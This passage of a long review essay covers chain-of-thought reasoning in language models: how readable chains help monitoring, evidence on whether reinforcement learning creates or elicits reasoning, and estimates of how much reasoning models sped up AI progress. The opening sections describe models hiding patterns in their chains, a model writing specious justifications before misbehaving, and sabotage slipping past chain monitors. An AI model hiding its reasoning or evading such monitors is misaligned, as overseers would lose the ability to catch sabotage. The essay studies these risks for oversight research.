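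One proposal for keeping trained chains honest is to have a second model paraphrase the chain during training, to remove any hidden code while keeping the ordinary meaning. Another is to have one model reason, with no reward for seeming safe, and a different model turn that reasoning into a presentable answer. Demski thinks paraphrasing could help, but only if the paraphraser can scramble every hidden pattern. He doubts that rewarding chains for being understandable would help, because text that looks normal may still contain a hidden pattern.

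### When a clean chain proves little

A fluent explanation may also give people unwarranted confidence. Barez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that people should not treat a chain of thought as an explanation of how the model reached its answer. A commenter on Brandes's post describes the text as a projection of the underlying reasoning, which remains hidden. The same commenter recalls an experiment in which researchers trained a version of Anthropic's model Claude to behave badly, and the model wrote specious justifications in its chain of thought before misbehaving. Someone who did not already know the behaviour was bad might have accepted them.

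Some made-up numbers show how this could go wrong. Suppose that a model attempts sabotage in 1% of tasks, that its chain reveals 80% of the attempts, and that the monitor never raises a false alarm. If a chain looks clean, the chance of sabotage falls from 1% to about 0.2%, a useful reduction. If the model hides its attempts better and its chain reveals only 10% of them, a clean chain lowers the chance only to about 0.9%. Clean chains may look the same in both cases, so the overseer needs another way to find out how often chains reveal sabotage.

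Korbak and colleagues give the same warning. They write that monitoring can catch some misbehaviour but is not strong evidence of safety when the task doesn't require written steps, and they recommend it only in addition to other methods. This is a good answer to the charge that readable chains are worthless, because a chain that contains a plan to cheat justifies stopping the model, even if a clean chain would have proved little. It's a weaker answer to the worry that readable chains make people overconfident, because a company in a hurry may treat clean chains as sufficient anyway. Researchers still need to measure how much the chains of current models reveal.

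### A temporary benefit and a lasting cost

If laboratories replaced written reasoning with something faster in a few years, the models would keep the abilities that written reasoning had helped them gain, but overseers would lose the text. Habryka predicted in 2023 that chains of thought would become less faithful as models improved, and that reasoning inside the network would take over. Another commenter on Christiano's post described how this might happen. Once readable agents are useful enough to make money, developers can use them to train systems that are no longer readable.

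Christiano's own plan included something similar. He wanted to use written reasoning to get better answers and then "distill the result back into the model", so that it could do more with less writing. He preferred to do this with rewards based on an overseer's judgement of each action rather than on the action's consequences. He thought this would be about as safe as having the model imitate people. But if the training worked, the text would contain less of the reasoning than before.

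The benefit may end, but the harm from the speed-up is also less permanent than the objection implies. Finding a method a year early moves later events forward by perhaps a year, or less if somebody else would soon have found it. Researchers lose some time to prepare but gain some time with readable models. A few years of readable reasoning could be worth more than a longer delay if they come when models are capable enough to teach researchers something but too weak to do great damage. Researchers also keep whatever they learn from the chains, even if later models no longer reason readably.

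The trade could still be a bad one. If safety researchers needed the lost months to finish something essential, what they learn from reading chains of thought may not make up for leaving it unfinished. The value of the trade also depends heavily on how long reasoning stays readable, and there were signs in 2026 that readability was declining.

### An accident of a capability method

Alexander calls chain of thought "purely a capabilities play" that "coincidentally" turned out to be very good for safety. This is largely true of the people who developed it but less true of the idea. In 2021, MIRI wanted visible thoughts for oversight, and Christiano traces his version of the idea to 2016, when he discussed training models to solve harder problems by reasoning in steps and dividing up tasks.

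The worry is that companies adopted readable reasoning because it worked, so they will drop it when something else works better. Alexander explains why they might want to. Inside the network, a thought is a vector of thousands of numbers, and the model has to squeeze it into words and then unpack it again before continuing. Passing the vector straight back to the first layer would avoid this bottleneck, but people don't yet know how to read such vectors. A commenter on Demski's post ranks four designs:

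1. ordinary language models with extra software that organises their work;
2. models trained to write long chains, with measures to keep the chains faithful;
3. the same without those measures, so that the chains develop into a specialised jargon;
4. models that reason in vectors and don't need text.

The commenter expects each design on the list to be more capable and less safe than the one before, and predicts that companies will move down it while finding reasons to call each step acceptable.

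Although readability arose by accident, it will last as long as text remains useful or somebody protects it. Alexander points out that models learned to reason from human writing, and that developers can't currently train a model to reason in vectors from start to finish. Companies therefore have a commercial reason, for now, to keep at least some of the reasoning in text. They may also want readability for its own sake, as DeepSeek did when it accepted slightly lower scores to keep R1's chains in one language.

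The industry has begun to recommend some protection. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, asks developers to measure monitorability and publish the results. It also advises them, "all else equal", not to train chains to "look nice". That condition rarely holds when such training could give a company a better model to sell. Korbak and colleagues are more specific, suggesting, for example, that developers might go back to an earlier version of a model if its chains become harder to monitor during training.

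Even developers who intend to follow these recommendations may fail to. OpenAI has reported that it accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning, which is the kind of pressure the recommendations warn against. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concludes that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused about releasing the affected models.

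### Compared with what?

Whether readable reasoning made up for the speed-up depends on what would have happened otherwise, and people in this dispute often have different alternatives in mind. In an exchange with Brandes, one critic's judgment changes with the alternative. The critic prefers models like o1 to equally capable models that reason silently, but concedes that adding o1-style training to a particular model makes it riskier, and would consider Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking more dangerous than plain Gemini 2.0 Flash. These views are consistent because the first comparison is between equally capable models, while the second is between a model and a more capable version of it.

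Brandes has in mind a world with no reasoning models. He objects to taking a level of capability as given, because the priority should be to avoid reaching a dangerous one. Compared with that world, readable reasoning probably does not make up for the cost, because a model that can't carry out a long attack is safer than one that can, even if an overseer will usually be able to read the plan. But somebody would have had to stop every laboratory from building reasoning models. One commenter put the chance of that at about zero, and Brandes agrees that it would be very hard. He would also accept a compromise in which developers prompt ordinary models to reason and give them tools, but don't use reinforcement learning to make them more capable. His critic replies that developers would then need models that can do more in each pass through the network, which are harder to oversee.

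If the complaint is that the research sped AI up, the alternative is the same models arriving later. Readability then counts for much less, because those models would presumably also have reasoned in text. But an earlier discovery could change how long people have to study readable models before AI becomes dangerous. Suppose that, with a discovery in 2024, dangerous systems would arrive in 2031, seven years later. If the discovery comes in 2022 instead and brings the danger forward by two years, to 2029, people still have seven years with readable models but two fewer years to prepare overall. If it brings the danger forward by only one year, to 2030, they have eight years with readable models and one year less overall. So an early discovery gives overseers more experience of readable reasoning only if slower progress later makes up some of the lost time, as Christiano's overhang argument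 predicts.

Christiano's claim about fixed capability, like most of the case for readable reasoning, depends on a comparison with a third alternative, in which equally capable models reason in a form nobody can read. Readable reasoning is clearly better than that, provided that the chains are at least somewhat faithful. The alternative is plausible, since around 2018, when OpenAI was training agents to play the video game Dota 2, many people concerned with AI safety expected advanced AI to come from reinforcement learning without any readable thoughts. But such systems would not necessarily have matched reasoning models by 2024. Larger models that answered directly had made little progress on hard arithmetic, and developers still can't train models to do all their reasoning in vectors. If silent models would have taken years longer to reach the same level, the discovery of written reasoning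 brought both the benefit of readability and the cost of faster progress.

The comparison with silent models of equal ability is the right one for a company choosing how to build its next system, and it strongly favours readable text. It is less suitable for judging the prompting research of 2020 to 2022. If others would have found the method a little later, they would have found it in readable form, so the early discovery deserves little credit for the readability. It deserves more if a delay would have given an unreadable method time to become established first.

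## Did prompting reveal an ability, or did training create it?

Prompting research matters less to the dispute over speed if later training created most of the models' reasoning ability. If models like GPT-3 and PaLM already had that ability, the research exposed a capability overhang that anyone with access to a large model could have used.

Wei's and Kojima's experiments did not settle this question, because worked examples might teach a model a method as well as reveal one it already had, and OpenAI had already trained the model Kojima used to follow instructions. Later researchers tried to separate these possibilities.

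### Reasoning without a prompt

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave models only the question and changed how the software picks tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the model's most likely next token. Wang and Zhou instead generated ten responses per question, starting each with a different one of the ten most likely first tokens and decoding greedily from there.

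In one problem, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and a man buys 16. Google's PaLM-2 Large answered $60 without any working when it used greedy decoding. When its response began with the tenth-ranked token, "We", it worked through the prices and reached the correct answer, $64.

To choose among the ten responses without an answer key, Wang and Zhou measured how far the probability of each answer token exceeded that of the runner-up. This gap was 0.994 for the $64 and 0.029 for the $60 from greedy decoding. Choosing the response with the largest gap raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 34.8% to 63.2%. Ordinary sampling with a majority vote reached only 40.6%, because the model nearly always began with the answer. A version that Google had trained further on instructions and many written chains of thought scored 67.8% with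 greedy decoding. So on school arithmetic, the base model (the model as pretraining leaves it) could already do most of what the extra training appeared to add.

The method worked less well on artificial puzzles with more steps. When the model had to track a coin through two possible flips, the method raised accuracy from 70% to 94%. With four possible flips, accuracy rose only from 48% to 55%, close to chance. Wang and Zhou concluded that the model does learn something from worked examples on such puzzles, because it copies the procedure in the prompt.

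### Worked examples that reason badly

If worked examples teach a model how to reason, flawed examples should make it reason badly. Boshi Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* by rewriting the working in the prompt so that it made no sense. One example asks how many chocolates are left if Leah has 32, her sister has 42 and they eat 35. The rewritten working calculates that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 10 to 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the right answer, 39.

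The model was text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 that Kojima had used. On 800 GSM8K questions it scored 15.4% with no working in the examples, 48.5% with valid working and 39.5% with invalid working, so the invalid examples produced about 73% of the gain from valid ones. When the model got a question right after seeing invalid examples, its own reasoning was almost always sound. Examples whose working used numbers and wording unrelated to their questions lowered the score to 11.0%. The examples seem mainly to have prompted the model to write relevant steps in a sensible order, which it already knew how to do.

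The model may have learned this after pretraining. Boshi Wang and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3, which had no instruction training, and found that worked steps helped it little. But instruction training can't be the whole explanation, because Wei's eight examples tripled PaLM's score on GSM8K even though Google had not given PaLM any such training.

### The best of many attempts

Reasoning models solve much harder problems than these, and a base model rarely solves such problems at the first attempt. Researchers therefore let it try many times and measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model is right 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, its pass@64 is

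1 − 0.95^64 ≈ 0.96

So a model that usually fails will almost certainly succeed at least once in 64 tries. In practice researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random k of them would include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 2 correct answers among 10 samples, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

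Training can raise pass@1, the ordinary accuracy, while lowering pass@k, the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves one of them half the time and never solves the other. Its average accuracy has risen from 5% to 25%, but its pass@64 has fallen from 96% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. They compared base models with versions that had undergone reinforcement learning on checked answers, though for programming and pictures the starting models already had some later training. The trained models were ahead at small k, and the models they started from caught up and usually overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds.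 In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested it on competition mathematics that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem American mathematics contest, a base model solved 23 problems at least once and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a group of programming problems, the trained model solved only one that its starting model had not.

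Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find, and makes it explore less. They contrast it with distillation, in which a model learns from chains written by a stronger model. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored well above its base model however many attempts each had.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result on easier problems. It examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small base model got wrong with greedy decoding and a trained version got right. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29.

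Pass@k is a generous measure because calculating it requires the answer key. A base model with a pass@256 of 69% produces at least one right answer in 256 attempts on 69% of the problems, but a user would have to find it among up to 255 wrong ones. Running tests can identify working programs, but taking a vote among answers to a mathematics problem works only if the right answer is also the most common. A high pass@k therefore shows that the ability exists in some form, but not that anyone could use it without a way to pick out the right answers.

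### Learning when to take a step

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, sorted the sentences in trained models' chains of thought into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. For each kind, they looked for a direction in the base model's activations that would make the base model take such a step. They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the trained model's activations determined which direction to add to the base model's activations.

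On three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap between the base models and four models trained only by reinforcement learning, although the researchers steered only 5% to 12% of the tokens. The largest base model scored 69.5% on GSM8K, its hybrid 95.5% and the trained model 97.2%. When the researchers added random directions instead, scores fell below those of the base models. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has.

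For distilled models, the hybrids recovered only 11% of the gap, which suggests that distillation teaches new ways of reasoning, unless the method failed to find the right directions. Recovery was also low, at about 20%, for QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained on written reasoning before applying reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained the public version of R1 in the same order, so the claim that training teaches a model when to reason fits R1-Zero better than the version most people used. The hybrids also recovered less on harder problems, and the largest closed only 60% of the gap on a sample from MATH. The researchers fitted the directions to predict the trained model's tokens, so the hybrids may have gained more from the trained model than timing.

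Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a small base model, Qwen3-4B, write solutions to 120 AIME problems. Wherever its first choice of token differed from the trained model's, at about 4% of positions, they substituted the trained model's token. The base model alone scored 10.0%, the trained model 19.3% and the mixture 18.4%, so the substitutions recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain.

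A typical response in this experiment ran to about 6,200 tokens, so 4% amounted to roughly 250 choices by the trained model. Its specific choices mattered. When the researchers instead used the base model's most likely token at the same positions, the score was only 14.7%. Inserting "Wait" by fixed rules also failed to reproduce the benefit of the later choices.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training merely makes the base model's likely responses even more likely. They used a sampler that raises the probability of each whole response to the fourth power, so that a response twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This improved scores slightly on MATH but not consistently on AIME. On hard problems, then, reinforcement learning had taught the model which of its less likely continuations to choose. The base model could continue well after those choices, but it didn't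 reliably make them.

### Lucky answers

A model can succeed at very large k by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. A base model that has roughly understood a problem can do much better than random guessing.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read some of the chains themselves. The base model had written at least one sound chain for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it solved. After removing AIME questions that were easy to guess, they found at least one sound chain for 5 of the 6 hard problems they could judge. The programming results also support them, since a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident.

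Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached a different result by counting an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a trained version, using another language model to judge each chain of thought several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure at every k up to 1,024, on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because the base model's training had ended before those questions came out.

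They also explain why rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's chains are sound, and sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time while unsound ones do so 10% of the time. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the average reward is 0.26. The average for sound chains is 0.64 higher and the average for unsound ones is 0.16 lower, so training makes sound reasoning more common even though nobody checks the reasoning. The argument fails on problems where a flawed method gives right answers more often than sound reasoning does.

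Wen and colleagues weaken the claim that base models can already do everything their trained versions can, but don't refute it. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and it disappeared on Minerva, a set with many physics questions. They used a model with only 8 billion weights as the judge and checked its judgments by hand on some of the hardest problems. Yue's group checked only a handful of AIME problems and used a smaller base model. Neither group had people read enough chains to settle how often the base models' late successes were real.

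### Longer training and longer tasks

Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, that the trained models in these comparisons may not have trained for long enough, or on varied enough problems. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's group saw new patterns of reasoning emerge, and suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and stopped before the models began to explore. But Liu's group acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Wen and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues, whose trained model kept its lead in pass@k up to 1,024 attempts, most clearly on recent programming problems.

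More training steps alone are not enough to create new ability, since pass@256 kept falling as training went on in Yue's experiment. But *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. It attributes most of the gain from short training to better formatting and other scaffolding, but allows that sustained training can modestly improve reasoning itself.

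Standard training may also stall because, as with STaR, a model can't learn from problems it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems at the edge of the model's ability. It presents a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, as a way past the base model's limits.

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning adds ability comes from agents, models that use tools over many rounds. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varies the number of attempts an agent gets and the number of rounds allowed in each. On tasks that required finding and combining information, the trained agent's lead grew with the number of attempts, whereas in mathematics it usually shrinks. The study found that training had mostly shifted the agent towards strategies it already had,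 and had improved its use of retrieved information more than its choice of searches.

Training can make new tasks possible without teaching any new kind of step. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a base model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model will succeed about 60% of the time. The base model's first 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail, so the ability would look new when measured by pass@k. Because a language model gives nearly every possible text some probability, the claim that "the base model could already do it" is clear only if it states a number of attempts.

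### Base models that have already read reasoning

All these comparisons depend on the assumption that the base model shows what ordinary pretraining provides. That assumption was fair for PaLM in 2022, but it is doubtful for the newer models used in most of these experiments, many of which are Qwen models.

Some base models have seen the test questions. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) cites a finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Yue and colleagues tested, could reproduce up to 54.6% of the prompts in MATH exactly. A model that has memorised a problem may also recall its solution if it gets enough attempts, which would raise its pass@k without any reasoning. Wen and colleagues say they can't tell whether Qwen2.5-32B solved the easier problems by reasoning or by recall, because they don't know what was in its training data.

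Base models may also have been trained on other models' chains of thought. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, rewarding right answers and giving it no written solutions to imitate, yet it settled on the opening "Alright, I have this problem". They cite another group's finding, also from 2026, that short openings from a model's training data, such as "Alright" for Qwen3, recover much of the gain from reinforcement learning. One plausible explanation is that the pretraining data included chains from earlier reasoning models, and that reinforcement learning led the model back to them. DeepSeek's base model was also trained on some answers written by OpenAI's models.

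If a laboratory uses reinforcement learning to train one model to check its work, and that model's reasoning chains end up in the next model's pretraining data, the next model seems to have gained the ability from pretraining alone. The ability is latent in the second model, but this isn't evidence about whether it was latent in GPT-3. Contamination can also exaggerate the benefit of reinforcement learning, if the training mainly teaches a model to retrieve solutions it has memorised.

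Researchers can avoid the problem by controlling the pretraining data. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) does this with artificial problems built from known basic operations. With the same total computation, adding a stage of training between pretraining and reinforcement learning gave results 10.8% better than reinforcement learning alone on the hardest unfamiliar problems. Models could apply their reasoning to a rare type of setting only if pretraining had included at least a little data from that setting. Results on small artificial tasks may not apply to large models, but these suggest that reinforcement learning builds on what earlier training provided and can't easily replace it.

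### Which tasks, and how much credit

For school arithmetic and simple questions of fact, the ability was mostly latent. PaLM had it in 2022, before there were reasoning models whose chains of thought could have been in its training data, and a few examples or a different first token could bring it out. This was a full overhang, because anyone with access to a large enough model could have used the ability immediately.

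Competition mathematics is a mixed case. Base models with up to 32 billion weights can often find a right answer within hundreds of attempts, and reinforcement learning mainly helps them find it in fewer. That is still a large practical difference, and no known prompt produces it. The best evidence also comes from models whose training data may have included the test questions or other models' reasoning. Training contributes more on long tasks with tools, because it can make success routine where it was previously too rare to observe. The same may be true of the leading companies' models, but outsiders can't compare them with their base versions.

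Prompting research deserves most of the credit for the jump in scores in 2022 and a smaller share of the credit for what reasoning models have done since. It showed that written steps were worth training on, but the later gains also needed reinforcement learning, problems with checkable answers, and a lot of computation.

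## How much earlier did these capabilities arrive?

A new technique can greatly improve models and still barely change when AI reaches a given level. If a laboratory finds a method that improves its models as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, but a rival would have published it a month later, the laboratory has brought the gain forward by only a month. So evidence that written reasoning made models much better doesn't show that the research sped AI up by much. The time saved needs a separate estimate, which is much harder to make than an estimate of the gain.

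### The size of the gain

Researchers often express a technique's benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement without the technique. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the simplest case, in which a gain of 2 means that a model predicts text equally well with half the training compute. The measure provides a common unit for techniques tested on different benchmarks, since ten extra points may be easy to get on one test and very hard on another.

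Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, applied the measure to techniques that people add to a model after its main training. The calculation has four steps:

1. Record the score of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Record its score with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the second score.
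4. Divide C′ by C.

They used only published results, which for chain-of-thought prompting were the scores Wei and colleagues had reported for PaLM. Google had trained each size of PaLM on the same 780 billion tokens, so training compute was proportional to the number of weights. On the arithmetic sets GSM8K and MAWPS, written steps improved the version with 62 billion weights more than moving up to 540 billion did, a gain of about 540/62, or 9. On a puzzle about joining letters from several words, written steps helped more than moving from 8 billion weights to 540 billion, a gain of over 67. Gains were smaller on most other tests and for some newer models.

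These figures are rough because the calculation compares one model size with another, and PaLM came in only three sizes. They also leave out the cost of using the technique. Davidson and colleagues estimate that writing out the steps makes each answer up to ten times as expensive. That increase matters far more to a company with millions of users than to someone demonstrating an ability.

A gain of 9 was not unusual, since most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5. A verifier that chose among 100 solutions had a gain of over 26 on a mathematics benchmark. Training the verifier on steps instead of outcomes, the work with a stated safety motive, brought a further gain of about 8 on one such benchmark. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions had a gain of over 3,900 on tests of following instructions and no gain on many other language tests. A compute-equivalent gain therefore describes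 one technique on one kind of test and is not a multiplier for AI in general. Davidson and colleagues also doubt that the gains multiply when developers combine techniques.

For reasoning models, the best available estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which appeared almost a year after o1. Epoch fitted a curve relating training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's non-reasoning models. From this curve, it estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Estimates from other benchmarks and pairs of models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of 10.

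Epoch also tried to separate the effect of the training from the effect of thinking for longer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch compared both modes with the previous version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two effects contributed about equally. If the total gain is tenfold, each effect accounts for a factor of about 3.2, because 3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10.

Epoch AI calls parts of its own method "quite suspicious". Nobody outside the companies knows for certain which ordinary model each reasoning model was built from, there were few data points, and some benchmark questions may have been in the training data. The estimate is good evidence that the gain was large, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

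### Which tasks gained

Prompting alone helped mainly with a few kinds of task. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) drew on 110 papers to collect 1,218 comparisons between written steps and direct answers. Written steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points in symbolic tasks, such as tracking objects or sorting words, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On everything else, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

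Their own tests, with 14 models and 20 sets of questions, showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad exam with questions from dozens of subjects, as much as 95% of the improvement from written steps came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. The steps helped mainly with carrying out calculations. A model that translated the problem into formal terms, paired with an ordinary solver program, did better than a model that reasoned in text throughout.

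Models trained to reason have improved on a wider range of tasks. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on only about 10% of the benchmarks it checked, including one on guessing a photograph's location, and gains of more than five points on most of the rest. But benchmarks probably overstate how widely the gains apply to ordinary work, because they mostly consist of questions with checkable answers, which are also the easiest to train on.

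Asking a current model to think step by step may add little, because developers have made this the default. Sprague and colleagues note that in 2024 ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already wrote out steps for reasoning problems without being asked. Testing such a model with and without the instruction measures only the effect of the instruction, so a small gain wouldn't mean that written reasoning had stopped being useful.

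### From a gain to a length of time

To convert a gain into time, one can ask how long ordinary growth in compute would take to deliver the same improvement. If the gain is G and training compute grows by a factor of g each year, the answer is

years of scaling = ln G / ln g

With a gain of 10 and compute growing fivefold a year, this is 2.303 / 1.609, or about 1.4 years.

Compute is not the only thing that improves. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates of how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result, and they range from about three to four times a year. If such progress continues alongside fivefold growth in compute, the combined factor is about 17.5 a year (5 × 3.5), and the same gain is worth much less time:

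| Gain | What it stands for | Years, compute alone (5× a year) | Years, compute and other methods (17.5× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | Reasoning training without longer thinking | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 10 | Reasoning models, central estimate | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 67 | Prompting, on the letter-joining puzzle | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | Reasoning models, top of the range | 2.9 | 1.6 |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher rate. At 60 times a year, better methods alone would match a tenfold gain in under seven months. But that figure describes how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. It probably includes the effect of reasoning training and whatever later developers learned from the first model's success, so it is a poor guide to what would have happened without reasoning models.

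None of these numbers is the counterfactual acceleration. They assume that without the technique, the field would have had nothing except scaling and unrelated improvements. In practice, somebody else might have found the technique first. If that would have taken d years, the research brought the gain forward by at most the smaller of the two figures:

time saved ≤ min(d, ln G / ln g)

Suppose that, without Wei and colleagues' paper, another group would have published the same result six months later. Then the paper made the gain of 10 available at most six months earlier, even though that gain is equivalent to 1.4 years of scaling. If the other group would have taken five years, scaling would have produced the same gain first, so the paper saved at most 1.4 years.

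The time saved may also be less than this limit, because a new method may not be usable until other things are ready. If a laboratory needs both a method and a sufficiently capable base model, and the model will not be ready until 2023, finding the method in January 2022 rather than July does not make the capability arrive sooner.

The limit from scaling is less reliable than the limit from rediscovery. Epoch AI warns that matching a very large gain through scaling might take more pretraining text than exists. On hard arithmetic, models that answered directly barely improved as they grew, so scaling might have taken far longer than the formula suggests. How soon somebody else would have thought of writing out the steps therefore matters more for those tasks.

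### How soon somebody else would have found it

The intervals between discoveries from 2020 to 2022 give a first estimate. AI Dungeon players came first, in July 2020, followed by Robertson two months later, Reynolds and McDonell five months after that, Nye and colleagues after another nine months, and Wei and colleagues after another two, in January 2022. The average interval is four and a half months. If discoveries come at random but at a steady rate, removing one delays the idea by about that long on average.

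The estimate depends on which discoveries were independent. Excluding Reynolds and McDonell, who had learned from GPT-3's users, the longest gap is 14 months. If Robertson had also picked up the trick from other players, it would be 16 months. But publication dates miss groups that were working on the same idea and gave up or changed direction when somebody else published first, and those groups would have shortened the wait.

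Without Wei's paper, a similar one would probably have appeared soon. The scratchpad paper by Nye and colleagues came out two months before it, and STaR two months after. Neither included the broad comparison that made Wei's paper so persuasive, but larger models were becoming available, so a delay of more than about six months seems unlikely.

Other techniques could have supplied part of the gain in the meantime. Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of more than 20 on mathematics for Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Sprague and colleagues found that a solver program did even better than written steps on the tasks where written steps helped most. Without chain-of-thought prompting, models would have remained poor at multi-step problems in words, but other software could have done much of the calculation.

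The record for reasoning models is clearer. DeepSeek released R1, with open weights, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview came out in September 2024. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one, R1 is at 139.7, between o1-preview (135.8) and the full o1 (142.7). Google released a reasoning model the day after R1, and Anthropic released one in February.

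DeepSeek had a working version of R1 even earlier. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek trained its V3 model partly on the output of this version, which was built on an older base model. V3 came out on 26 December 2024, so the early R1 must have existed less than 105 days after OpenAI announced o1. DeepSeek may well have begun its work before it heard of o1.

Without OpenAI, reasoning models might have arrived more than four months later. Competitors learned from the o1 announcement that large-scale reinforcement learning worked and that models improved the longer they thought, so the 130 days may measure how long it takes to copy a known success. According to second-hand press accounts, OpenAI made its breakthrough in 2023, which would put it a year or more ahead of DeepSeek. A company that had to find the approach itself, and persuade its managers to pay for it, might have needed most of that time.

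### The record since 2024

If reasoning models brought capabilities forward by a year or more, overall measures of progress should show it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looks for a change of pace in the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch took the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two straight lines that meet at a point. In the best fit, the index rises by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that. The later rate could plausibly be from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one.

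METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI can do on its own, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI found that progress on this measure became about 40% faster in October 2024. METR reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, which is consistent with progress having sped up. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20% and would make the latest doubling time slightly longer.

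Reasoning models could still explain the change on Epoch's index, even though its estimated date, April 2024, is five months before o1-preview, and Epoch's 90% interval ends on 19 August 2024, more than three weeks before that release. Epoch required the two lines to meet. If progress jumped in September and then became faster, the best-fitting bend would fall earlier, because the line has to steepen before the jump to reach the top of it.

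Epoch AI's later *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each predicted later results. On three of these measures, the capabilities index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best fit was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data allow for a sudden jump but don't establish one.

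Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and other models by 6. Extended backwards, the two trend lines cross in about February 2024, seven months before o1-preview was released. A jump in capabilities with o1-preview in September is therefore consistent with the overall trend bending upwards in April.

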